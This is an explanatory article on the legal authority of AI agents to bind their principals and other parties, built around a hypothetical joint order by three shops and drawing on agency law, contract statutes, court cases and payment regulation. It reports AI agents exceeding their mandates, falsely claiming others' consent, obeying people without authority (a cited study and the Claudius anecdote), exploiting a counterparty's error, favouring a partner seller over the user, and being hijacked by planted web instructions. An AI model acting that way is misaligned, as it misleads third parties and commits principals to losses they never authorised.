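# The authority of an AI agent to bind other agents and parties to shared commitments

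## What it means for an AI agent to bind someone

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. It looks things up, exchanges messages, operates other programs and, increasingly, buys things. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and anyone else who deals with it is a third party. Both terms come from the law of agency, which developed around human representatives. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning notes that this law has to deal with three relationships because it usually involves three parties. To bind someone is to create a commitment that continues to apply to them even if they no longer want it.

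Agents already make deals with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for employees in the company's San Francisco office, a separate AI agent represented each buyer and seller. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, no human signed off while the agents traded, and in the one version of four that counted as real, people handed over the items their agents had traded. It is harder to say who is bound when some of the people concerned have an agent with a narrower job, or no agent at all.

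Suppose three shops, Ash, Birch and Cedar, could place a $24,000 joint order with a supplier, each paying $8,000. Ash's agent may spend up to $10,000 per order. Birch's owner told Birch's agent only to collect prices. Cedar has no agent in the conversation. Ash's agent tells the supplier, "all three shops agree". Who is now committed, and to what?

At first glance, Ash probably owes its $8,000 and Birch and Cedar owe nothing, but even Ash's debt is uncertain. If the supplier is selling three lots at $8,000 each, Ash's share is within its agent's limit. If the supplier is selling one lot and expects any one of the buyers to cover the whole price, the agent has exceeded its limit by $14,000. Ash may also have wanted the stock only at the joint-order price, which might no longer be available once it turns out that two of the three buyers never agreed.

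### A legal duty, a software lock and other people's reliance

"Committed" can mean three things. Ash can have a legal duty that a court would enforce. Software can make the matter hard to undo by releasing a payment or executing a contract written as code. Other agents and people can rely on the statement and arrange their affairs around it. Any of these can happen without the other two.

Suppose the supplier has offered Ash a separate lot for $8,000 and Ash's agent accepts. If the agent's acceptance counts as Ash's own, Ash has a duty to pay from then on, even though no money has moved and the supplier has not yet started filling the order or turned away another customer.

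Suppose instead that the shops keep a shared purchasing account holding $8,000 from each of them, and that the account's software pays out whenever it receives a message marked as approved by all, without checking where the mark came from. Ash's agent sends such a message and $24,000 leaves the account. Birch and Cedar have agreed to nothing and may well have a claim to get their money back, but the supplier now has it. The agent has locked in their payment without binding either shop by contract.

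In payment law, a technical procedure can have legal effects of its own. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a commentary on US law, a bank and its customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure for commercial payment orders. If the bank then follows that procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. This rule covers the customer's position with its bank, and whether the customer is also bound to buy from the supplier is a separate question. In any case, some person or company must bear the loss, because under US law an AI wallet may be able to move money but cannot be held responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

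Others can rely on an agent's statement without making a payment or a contract. The supplier's agent might read "all three shops agree", reserve the whole lot and refuse another buyer. A carrier's agent might book a truck. Birch's agent might stop collecting prices because the order looks settled. These actions don't make Birch or Cedar owe anything for the goods, but they cost people money and make the false statement harder to take back. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* describes how, by the time anyone asks whether the agent had authority, somebody has already paid, shipped or extended value, and the argument is about who bears the loss.

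In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a scripted workplace chat to test how readily six language models take someone's word that a request has been cancelled or revived. A team member asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. In one version, the person who asked then cancels, and a colleague with no authority over the request tells the assistant to go ahead anyway. When the operator had set no rule about who may cancel or revive a request, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67 to 100 percent of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8 percent. In another version, a colleague only reports that the person who asked has cancelled. Four of the models checked with that person in at most 10 percent of runs, and the other two did so in 32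 and 44 percent. A one-paragraph policy raised the rate of checking to between 49 and 100 percent, depending on the model.

These were short scripts about small errands, so the percentages should not be applied to a $24,000 order, but they do make the scenario with the supplier's agent look plausible. An anecdote from a real deployment does too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that an employee told Claudius, the agent running a shop in Anthropic's office, that someone named "Big Mihir" had been elected manager, but offered no evidence. Claudius accepted the change at once and took control away from the AI system that had been acting as chief executive.

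### Authority as a power to change commitments

The notion of a legal power best explains what Ash's agent had with regard to Ash but lacked with regard to Birch and Cedar. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated this notion from the looser word "right" in the early twentieth century. In his sense, someone has a power when they can change a legal relation by their own choice. A person subject to that power has a liability, which here means that their legal position can be changed, not that they already owe something.

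When the supplier offers Ash a lot for $8,000, Ash owes nothing and the supplier does not yet have to deliver. But until the offer lapses or the supplier withdraws it, Ash has the power to put duties on both of them by accepting, and the supplier has the matching liability. When Ash's owner appoints an agent, the owner similarly gives the agent a power to change what Ash owes, which makes Ash liable to such changes. Authority, then, is the power, granted by someone entitled to grant it, to change what a principal is committed to.

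Permission to act is different from the power to bind. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which concerns a computer language for writing down norms, makes this distinction. Signing a purchase agreement is the use of a power, because it creates an obligation to pay, and an actor who lacks permission to do something may still have the power to do it. Suppose Ash's owner introduces the agent to the supplier as the shop's buyer, then privately tells the agent to stop buying there. If the agent orders anyway, it breaks its instructions, but the order may still bind Ash because the supplier had good reason to believe the agent had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority, as opposed to actual authority, which the principal really gave. Birch's agent is the reverse case, because it has permission to talk to the supplier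 but no power to commit Birch to a purchase.

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci and Lu, distinguishes capability, which is what a system is able to do, from authority, which is the legitimate right to act. The report is an undated early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on specifications for digital identity. Human organisations keep capability and authority separate through rules, professional norms and employees' understanding of the difference. Software has to be designed to keep them separate, with access controls and checks at the moment of action. Where those are missing, Bucci and Lu write, the distinction is lost and systems act up to the limit of what they can do.

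*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can construct a valid order to a broker, although its limits forbid it to place one. A prompt that assigns the agent a role may steer its behaviour, but it neither enlarges the authority that the principal set nor enforces the limits on it. Calling Birch's agent a "purchasing manager" in its instructions would not by itself authorise it to buy anything.

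Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, turn the same idea into a formal test. Their model has two layers. The operational layer records which actions each party can perform in the current state of the world, so can(B, sell) is true when a broker B is able to sell the goods. The institutional layer records who currently holds which powers and duties, such as pow(B, sell). In the simple version where each power covers one action, the test for legitimacy is that ability never outruns power:

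can(a, t) implies pow(a, t), for every party a and every action t.

A second, converse test is that nobody should hold a power or duty they can no longer carry out.

In their example, an owner entrusts goods to the broker and instructs him to sell them. If the broker goes bankrupt before selling, the rules of the example cancel his power to sell. But the goods are still on his premises and nothing physically stops a sale, so can(B, sell) stays true while pow(B, sell) becomes false. Marino and colleagues call this an illegitimate ability. If a creditor seizes the goods after the owner's instruction, the broker has the opposite problem, a duty to sell goods he no longer has. The insolvency rules in the example are simplified, and the model does not determine whether a sale without power still transfers ownership, which a buyer would care about most. But a designer can use the model to see where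 such gaps can open. One could easily open at Ash if the owner withdraws the agent's spending authority on Friday but the payment credential keeps working until Monday. The agent could then still spend over the weekend without authority.

Influence is the last of the three. Bucci and Lu hold that systems which analyse or recommend do not exercise authority, however much they shape what others decide. A system exercises authority, on their account, when it spends or commits something, or changes the environment it works in. This distinction is sensible for payment systems but fits contracts less well, because a party can accept a contract with words alone. "All three shops agree" looks like a report, but for Ash it may also be an acceptance, and so an exercise of authority. For Birch and Cedar it is only a claim, which may strongly influence the supplier without changing what those two shops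 owe.

### Where the authority has to come from

Bucci and Lu also make the stronger claim that "No automated system generates authority of its own". Whatever authority such a system uses must have come from a principal, who either had the right to act in the first place or received it from somebody else. Their draft assumes this without testing it, and as a version 0.1 document with the status "Pre-Draft", it has no weight as a standard. Still, the claim holds in the cases that seem to contradict it. A shop has to honour an order it had privately forbidden because it had earlier introduced the agent to the other party. A business has to bear the loss from an unauthorised payment because it had agreed to the bank's security procedure. In both cases, the principal is responsible because of something it did, and the agent's own claim to have authority plays no part.

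A lawyer might object to saying that an AI agent has authority at all. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews a forthcoming article by Deborah DeMott, who was the sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's restatement of US agency law. DeMott regards agentic AI as an instrumentality that its user deploys, and denies that it is a common law agent of the user or the developer. On this view, Ash's agent is a tool, the $10,000 limit is a setting on the tool, and the legal question is what Ash did with it. This would change the legal basis for Ash's duty, but it would not give the agent any more power to bind Birch or Cedar.

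A mandate is a recorded statement of what an agent may agree to, within what limits and for how long. Ash's agent has a mandate to place orders up to $10,000, and Birch's agent has one to collect prices. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that the principal can revoke a mandate. Some payment systems already record mandates in a form that machines can check. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate, tied to the contents of the transaction by a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants that links an acting agent to the principal from whom its authority comes. If Ash's agent delegates negotiation to a second agent, the chain has two links, and the second agent takes orders from the first but ultimately acts for Ash. Under a rule known as attenuation,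 no agent in the chain can pass on more authority than it was given.

### Its own principal, other principals and people who are absent

In Ash's case, the chain of authority has only one grant, from the owner to the agent. The remaining question is whether the order falls within that grant.

No chain of authority runs from Birch to Ash's agent, and Ash cannot create one. Even if Ash's owner raised the agent's limit to $100,000, the agent could not commit Birch's money, because Ash has no power over that money to delegate. A reply of "fine" from Birch's agent would not help either, since its mandate covers only prices. Somebody entitled to act for Birch has to widen that mandate or approve the order. The supplier may be unable to see what the mandate contains. Binding other agents and their principals is therefore harder than binding one's own principal, because each principal must grant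 authority separately and the agent seeking the deal cannot supply the missing grants.

Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* reports that in March 2026 a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction in a case Amazon had brought against the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Users had expressly authorised the agent to act for them, but Amazon had prohibited its access, and the court held that the users' permission did not override Amazon's prohibition. The order has limited reach because it was preliminary and concerned access to a website under hacking law, not the making of a contract. Its reasoning still applies to contracts, since a user can authorise an agent to act for the user in a transaction but cannot give permission on behalf of the other party.

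Cedar's position is worse than Birch's because Cedar has nobody in the conversation to object. Birch has an agent there, which might notice the false statement and contradict it, or pass a question on to someone who can answer. Cedar has also given the supplier no words or conduct from which to infer consent, and its silence is not evidence of consent because it may not know there is anything to object to.

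An agent could still bind an absent party. Suppose the three shops had signed a buying-group agreement last year that lets any one of them order for all, up to $8,000 each. If Ash had passed that power on to its agent, the agent might be able to create a joint commitment, which the shops hold together and none of them can cancel alone. Cedar would then owe its $8,000 because it had signed the agreement, even though it took no part in the conversation.

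## When an AI agent's act binds its own principal in law

US courts have long had rules for when a human buyer's acceptance binds the shop that sent the buyer. The usual summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 2006. Courts often follow it, though it is not legislation. Under these rules, a human agent's act binds the principal if the principal authorised it beforehand (actual authority), gave the other side good reason to believe it was authorised (apparent authority), or accepts it afterwards (ratification). Lawyers disagree about whether software can be an agent in this sense, but the stakes are easier to see after applying the rules to Ash's and Birch's agents as if they were people.

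### What the principal told the agent

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, at the time it acts, that the principal wants it to act that way. The belief must fit the principal's "manifestations" to the agent, or what the principal has said or done to express a wish.

With its $10,000 limit, Ash's agent has actual authority to accept a separate lot for $8,000, but not a deal that could leave Ash owing the whole $24,000. The limit alone doesn't settle whether the agent has authority to accept an $8,000 share of a joint order that the other two shops never agreed to. A sensible buyer who knew that Birch was only collecting prices would hardly believe that Ash's owner wanted the order to go ahead on a false statement. Under the Restatement, actual authority also ends when circumstances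 change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree.

Birch's agent has no actual authority to buy. An instruction to collect prices probably covers small related steps, such as asking about delivery dates, but not accepting an offer.

No set of instructions covers everything, so actual authority includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who asks an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. A courier charges $95 and the post office charges $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, choosing the courier is probably reasonable and therefore authorised. Spending $150 would not be authorised, and a human agent would have to pay the extra $50.

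Shopping software makes implied limits harder to work out. Riedl and Desai mention an AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Its user presumably wanted a sensible price without having said so. But they point out that just after an outbreak of bird flu, it would be difficult to weigh the higher price against going without a staple food. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), by a start-up that lets AI agents manage real businesses, describes an agent that offered customers credits at its "Happy Hour" price, which the company considered effectively a loan on abysmal terms. A shopkeeper can normally run promotions without asking, but I doubt that any owner who tells an agent to run the shop means to let it borrow from customers.

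Software can also lose its instructions. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy for the staff and later lost track of it. Suppose Ash's agent similarly loses the $10,000 limit from its memory during a long negotiation. A human buyer who forgets a limit doesn't gain authority to exceed it. The sensible equivalent for software is to ask what a reasonable person with all of Ash's instructions in front of them would have believed, which can be answered even if the software believes nothing.

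### What the principal led the other side to believe

Apparent authority exists to protect people like the supplier, who usually can't see what Ash's owner told the agent. As Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes. Either belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did.

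Suppose Ash's owner emails the supplier, "our agent handles our ordering", without mentioning a limit. If the agent orders $12,000 of stock for Ash, the order probably binds Ash, because the owner's email gave the supplier reason to think the agent could place it. An order that makes Ash responsible for $24,000 on behalf of three shops is less likely to bind Ash. If Ash has never ordered more than $3,000 at a time, a reasonable supplier would probably check with the owner first.

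An agent cannot create apparent authority through its own claims. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If Birch's agent writes "I am authorised to buy for Birch", the message adds nothing to the agent's authority. If Birch's owner introduced the agent to the supplier last month as the shop's buyer, the agent's order might bind Birch because of that introduction.

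Unlike the Restatement's definition of apparent authority, the jury instruction also requires the third party to have relied on the principal's conduct to its detriment. The difference could matter if Ash's agent accepts an offer and the owner cancels five minutes later, before the supplier has reserved any stock or turned anyone away. The supplier could already have a contract under the Restatement's definition, but under the jury instruction it would still have to show some harm from relying on what Ash said or did.

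It is less clear how much a principal communicates just by putting an agent to work. A supplier can reasonably guess what a human "purchasing manager" may buy, because other businesses recognise that job. AI agents have no comparable job descriptions yet. One "shopping assistant" may only be able to compare prices, while another may have a company card and permission to spend thousands. Until trade customs develop, a supplier who relies on the label alone has a weak argument that the agent had authority. The argument is much stronger if the supplier can point to the principal's emails or to past orders that the principal paid for.

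An AI agent may have real authority over some transactions but not others, as Luna does. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs gave Luna a $100,000 budget, internet access and a corporate credit card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to Moneywise, however, the founders signed the lease themselves and the company's operations team still approves significant purchases. A wholesaler who sees Luna pay for several ordinary deliveries with the company's card could reasonably think that Luna is allowed to order more of the same. If one such order needs internal approval that nobody gave, the company may still have to pay, because the wholesaler had no way of knowing about the approval rule. The card would be poor evidence, though, that Luna could sign a three-year lease.

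Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under the Restatement, it ends when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If Ash's owner withdraws the agent's authority on Friday without telling the supplier, an order the agent places on Saturday may still bind Ash. Telling the agent is not enough to prevent this, and disabling its payment credential may not be enough either if the supplier accepts orders on account.

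Some agents order through an ordinary web form without revealing that they act for anybody. Under the Restatement, the "undisclosed principal" behind such an agent can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal. Ash therefore couldn't count on escaping an otherwise ordinary order just because the form showed neither its name nor its agent's spending limit. Riedl and Desai consider disclosure a neglected problem in the design of AI agents, since a seller may want to know who it is dealing with before it agrees.

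Birch faces a different risk if its owner learns what is going on and does nothing. Under the Restatement's estoppel rule, someone who never authorised an agent can still be liable to a third party who justifiably changed position because they mistakenly believed the deal was on that person's account. The rule applies if the person carelessly caused the belief, or knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose Birch's owner reads "all three shops agree" in the evening, ignores it, and the supplier turns away another buyer the next morning. Birch may then have to compensate the supplier. If only Birch's agent saw the message, the answer is less certain. The law generally treats what a human employee learns on the job as known to the employer, but it may not treat every line of text an AI agent processes the same way.

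### Approval after the fact

Under the Restatement, a principal ratifies an agent's act by accepting it afterwards, in words or through conduct such as keeping the goods. The act then takes effect as if it had been done with actual authority. The agent must have acted, or claimed to act, for the principal. The principal must know the material facts and accept the whole transaction before the other side withdraws.

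Suppose Ash's agent has committed the shop to the whole $24,000 lot. Ash's owner can ratify the purchase, but she can't take a third of the goods at the joint-order price and leave the rest with the supplier. If she ratifies it because she thinks Birch and Cedar have agreed to pay their shares, she doesn't know the material facts, and her ratification may not bind the shop. Ash's agent also claimed to speak for Birch without authority, so Birch's owner can ratify the deal if the price is good and the supplier has not yet pulled out. That approval would make Birch liable for $8,000.

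Luna's hiring looks like a real case of ratification, but probably not a clear-cut one. Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and conducted about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each over Google Meet, according to News Anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and that their formal employer is Andon Labs. In its launch post, the company added "For now" to its statement that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

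Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told USA Today that apart from the lease Luna had "full autonomy", as Moneywise reports. On that account, Luna had actual authority to choose the staff before the interviews began, so the company had no need to ratify the hires. If Luna lacked that authority, the company could have ratified the hires by knowingly employing the two workers. The formal employment contracts might also have been the company's own acts, with Luna only selecting the people. Whether an agent has authority matters to an applicant who receives its offer and resigns from another job before any human has approved the hire. The applicant may already have a contract if the agent had authority when it made the offer, but the company can still decline if the hire depends on ratification.

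Humans approved Luna's first dismissal before it took effect. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and staff at Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to look for its own attendance policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Because the company itself dismissed the worker, nobody needed to ratify the decision afterwards. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* concludes that the employment structure was "doing the safety work" and that an ordinary employer probably would not provide the same protection.

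Ratification is most likely to happen unnoticed with routine orders. Luna's *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website in the agent's voice, lists tinned seafood, greeting cards and art consignment deals that the agent approved without prior human approval. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence of how the company works. Still, if Andon Labs knew how an unauthorised order for tins had come about and sold them anyway, the sale could ratify the purchase. An owner who never looks at the orders can argue that they didn't know the facts, but that argument is weaker if they knew they were missing details and kept the goods anyway.

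### The objection that software cannot be an agent

Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's commentary also treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and its Reporter, DeMott, treats agentic AI the same way.

The objection starts from the definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Ash's agent has instructions but never consented to anything. It also can't owe duties. A human agent must act loyally and stay within their actual authority, and one who spends $150 instead of $100 may have to pay back $50. Riedl and Desai point out that the law disciplines human agents through financial and even criminal penalties, which can't be imposed on software.

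A principal can be worse off if the law treats its agent as only a tool. Suppose Ash's agent orders the whole $24,000 lot despite its $10,000 limit. Under agency law, Ash can argue that the agent exceeded its authority and that the supplier had no good reason to think the order was authorized. If the software is only a tool, the order looks more like one that Ash sent itself. The limit is then a private setting that failed, much as if Ash's owner had typed an extra zero, and Ash may have to rely on the narrower law of mistake.

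In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued at length for applying agency law to artificial agents, partly because the concept of authority gives courts a principled way to decide which of a program's contracts should bind its user. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economics of principal-agent problems to identify what can go wrong when an agent has discretion and knows more than its principal. He is less confident that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work, because AI agents may act too quickly and opaquely.

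Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, borrow less from agency law. They think applying it directly is not the best way to understand or manage AI agents, so they use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can pursue with their own methods. One such method is the application programming interface (API), through which one program makes requests to another. If the supplier's API lets Birch's agent ask for prices but not place orders, a dispute about whether the agent had authority to buy is unlikely to arise. Desai and Riedl also worry that treating software as a human representative helps those who want to argue that it has general intelligence or even consciousness.

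The duty of loyalty shows both the use and the limits of comparing AI agents to human agents. In an example from Riedl and Desai's earlier paper, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The comparison helps identify a harm that a spending limit would miss, since $450 is within the limit. But the software has no duty to breach, so the user would have to bring a claim against the company behind it. The purchase may well still bind the user, especially if the seller did nothing wrong.

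I think the case against treating AI agents as legal agents is strong where the law needs someone who can promise, owe or pay. It is much weaker for apparent authority, which depends on what the principal did and what the third party reasonably believed, not on the agent's state of mind. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority refers to "an agent or other actor", although its drafters presumably had people in mind. Actual authority needs more adjustment, because a court would have to replace the agent's reasonable belief with a reasonable reading of the principal's instructions. It can do so without deciding that Ash's agent is a person.

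### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislators dealt with part of this problem before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without human review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. If Ash's agent and the supplier's agent agree on a price at 3 a.m., Ash can't get out of the contract just because no one was awake.

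The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't settle when an action is attributable. Attribution is easy for an ordinary $8,000 purchase by software that Ash set up to make purchases, but for a $24,000 order that Ash had told the software never to place, it depends on the same dispute about authority and tools. The uniform act has a rule for mistakes, but it mainly helps a human who presses the wrong button while dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct the error, and it was not written for a buyer whose own program makes the error.

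UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, addressed attribution more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

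Suppose Ash's agent orders 3,000 crates of candles when Ash has never bought more than 30. The order is Ash's, since Ash uses the agent to buy stock. But if Ash had no reason to expect such an order and the supplier could see from past purchases that something had gone wrong, the supplier can't hold Ash to it. An order for 40 crates would probably stand. Apparent authority would give a similar result, but would require treating the software as an agent in law. A model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

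### What two courts decided

The best-known case about a chatbot's promise was not decided on agency or contract law. Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after their grandmother died. The chatbot's answer indicated that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but it linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application.

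In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

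Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had authority to grant a discount. The damages equalled the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares, so Moffatt got roughly what a binding promise would have delivered, but the two kinds of claim will not always lead to the same sum. The decision also has limited weight. Air Canada presented no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used and failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The decision is still a useful warning to companies that hope to blame their software as though it were a separate person.

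The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) examined automated agreement much more closely in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using its own software. In April 2017, after Quoine failed to make necessary changes to its systems, the exchange ran short of orders. Its software then closed the positions of other traders, who had borrowed money to trade, and placed buy orders for them at the best available price. The only matching offers came from B2C2's software, which was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin per unit, far above the market price. Quoine discovered the trades and reversed them.

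The majority held that the programs had formed binding contracts even though neither side knew beforehand that the trades would happen or on what terms. It relied partly on a 2007 English case in which insurers had agreed to let software issue policies automatically, and so had to honour policies they didn't yet know about. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) reports that Quoine had breached its contract with B2C2 by reversing the completed trades, despite the error in its own software.

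Quoine had argued that the trades were void for a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. The majority assessed B2C2's knowledge by looking at what its programmer, Mr Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the extreme prices, and whether he had meant to profit from such a mistake. It accepted that he had included those prices mainly to ensure that the software always had a price to work with and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. It also thought that the other traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, rather than about the terms of a contract.

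Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not submit unconditionally to whatever results. He thought a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which suggested that he recognised the error at once. Mance also questioned whether Quoine had apparent authority to bind one of the traders to sell assets that didn't exist, since Quoine could not have had actual authority to sell them. Neither side had explored the point, so the court did not resolve it.

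The majority's method works best for deterministic software, which gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The judges could infer from the extreme prices why Boonen wrote them into the code. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems that can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose the supplier tells a language-model agent only to maximise profit, and the agent works out during a negotiation that Ash's agent misreads quantities. The supplier's programmer never thought about misread quantities, so an inquiry into the programmer's mind might find nothing, even though the agent exploited the error. Mance's question would still have an answer, because any human supplier who read the exchange could see that Ash had not meant to buy 3,000 crates. I find his approach more convincing for agents like these, although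 it leaves businesses less certain which overnight deals will remain binding.

Neither case decides what happens when a language-model agent breaks an explicit spending limit. The 2026 injunction over Perplexity's shopping agent does not decide it either, because that dispute was about access to Amazon's website.

### Who pays when the authority was missing

When a human agent claims authority they don't have, the third party can usually sue the agent. Under the Restatement, someone who purports to make a contract for another person implicitly warrants that they have the power to do so. If they don't, they owe the third party compensation, including the profit it expected from the deal. The agent isn't liable if the principal ratifies the contract, if the agent made clear that they gave no such warranty, or if the third party knew that the agent lacked authority.

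Suppose the supplier believes "all three shops agree" and turns away a rival who would have paid $21,000 for everything. Ash pays $8,000 for its share, but Birch and Cedar refuse to pay, and the supplier can sell their shares elsewhere for only $10,000 in total, leaving it with $18,000. If a human buyer had made the false statement, the supplier could claim $6,000 from that buyer, the difference between the $16,000 it expected from Birch and Cedar and the $10,000 it received. An AI agent has no money of its own and no legal personality, so a warranty from it would be worth nothing.

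The supplier's best alternative may be a claim against Ash for carelessly giving false information, like the one in *Moffatt*. But damages would put the supplier only where it would have been without the false statement. The supplier would have sold to the rival for $21,000, so it would recover $3,000 rather than $6,000. It would also have to show that Ash was careless and that it reasonably relied on the statement. Suppliers who want more protection could ask Ash's owner for a written warranty before they deal with the agent, or insist on a signed mandate showing what the agent may agree to.

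If money has already moved, payment law decides how much of the loss the customer can pass to a bank or card issuer. The main US rules depend on the kind of payment:

| Rule | Payments covered | What the customer may lose on an unauthorised payment | Difficulty when the customer's own agent paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments | Up to $50 after prompt notice of a lost or stolen card or code, up to $500 after late notice, and possibly more if the consumer doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the statement | A payment by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code generally counts as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise |
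| Regulation Z | Credit card payments | Up to $50 | A payment is not unauthorised if the card's user had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Mostly business transfers between bank accounts, such as wires | Nothing by default, but potentially the full amount if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer can shift the loss back by proving that the order didn't come from someone it had entrusted with payments or from a leak on its own side |

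Ash can't use Regulation E for its business account, because the rule protects consumers. If its agent pays $24,000 with the shop's credit card, Ash's liability under Regulation Z again depends on whether the agent had authority. The card issuer will argue that Ash made the agent look entitled to pay by giving it the card, while Ash will argue that the agent looked entitled to pay only up to $10,000. I expect the issuer to have the better argument unless the merchant had reason to know about the limit. A consumer whose shopping agent overspends with a debit card may have a similar problem under Regulation E, because the consumer gave the agent access.

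The law is less clear if an outsider hijacks the agent, for example by planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads. The consumer never gave the card to the outsider, but did give it to the software that made the payment. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by a "person" other than the consumer, without actual authority, and its drafters did not have hijacked software in mind. A court could treat the hijacker as the person who initiated the transfer, which would protect the consumer, or hold that the consumer's own tool made the transfer.

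The shops' shared purchasing account paid out $24,000 based on a statement from Ash's agent. Article 4A could cover that payment if a bank operated the account. The bank might argue that the three shops had agreed to let it act on any message marked as approved by all. But anyone can type that mark, so it is probably not a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank would probably have to refund at least the $16,000 that Birch and Cedar never agreed to spend. If the bank had required a separate code from each shop, and Birch's owner had stored Birch's code where its price-collecting agent could use it, Birch would find it much harder to recover its $8,000.

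## How others can tell whom an agent acts for and what it may agree to

If Birch's owner keeps the shop's payment code where the price-collecting agent can use it, the bank receives the same code whether the owner or the agent enters it. The bank can tell from the code that somebody with access to Birch's secrets approved a payment, but not who approved it or whether the owner wanted $8,000 to go to this supplier.

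A login has never shown that the account holder approved a particular purchase, but this mattered less when people did their own shopping. The person who logged in also chose the goods and paid, so the seller could treat the account holder and the person making the choices as the same. Mondaq's series on agentic commerce points out that an agent separates the two, so the login can be genuine while the seller still can't tell whether the customer authorised this purchase or only "something in the neighborhood of it".

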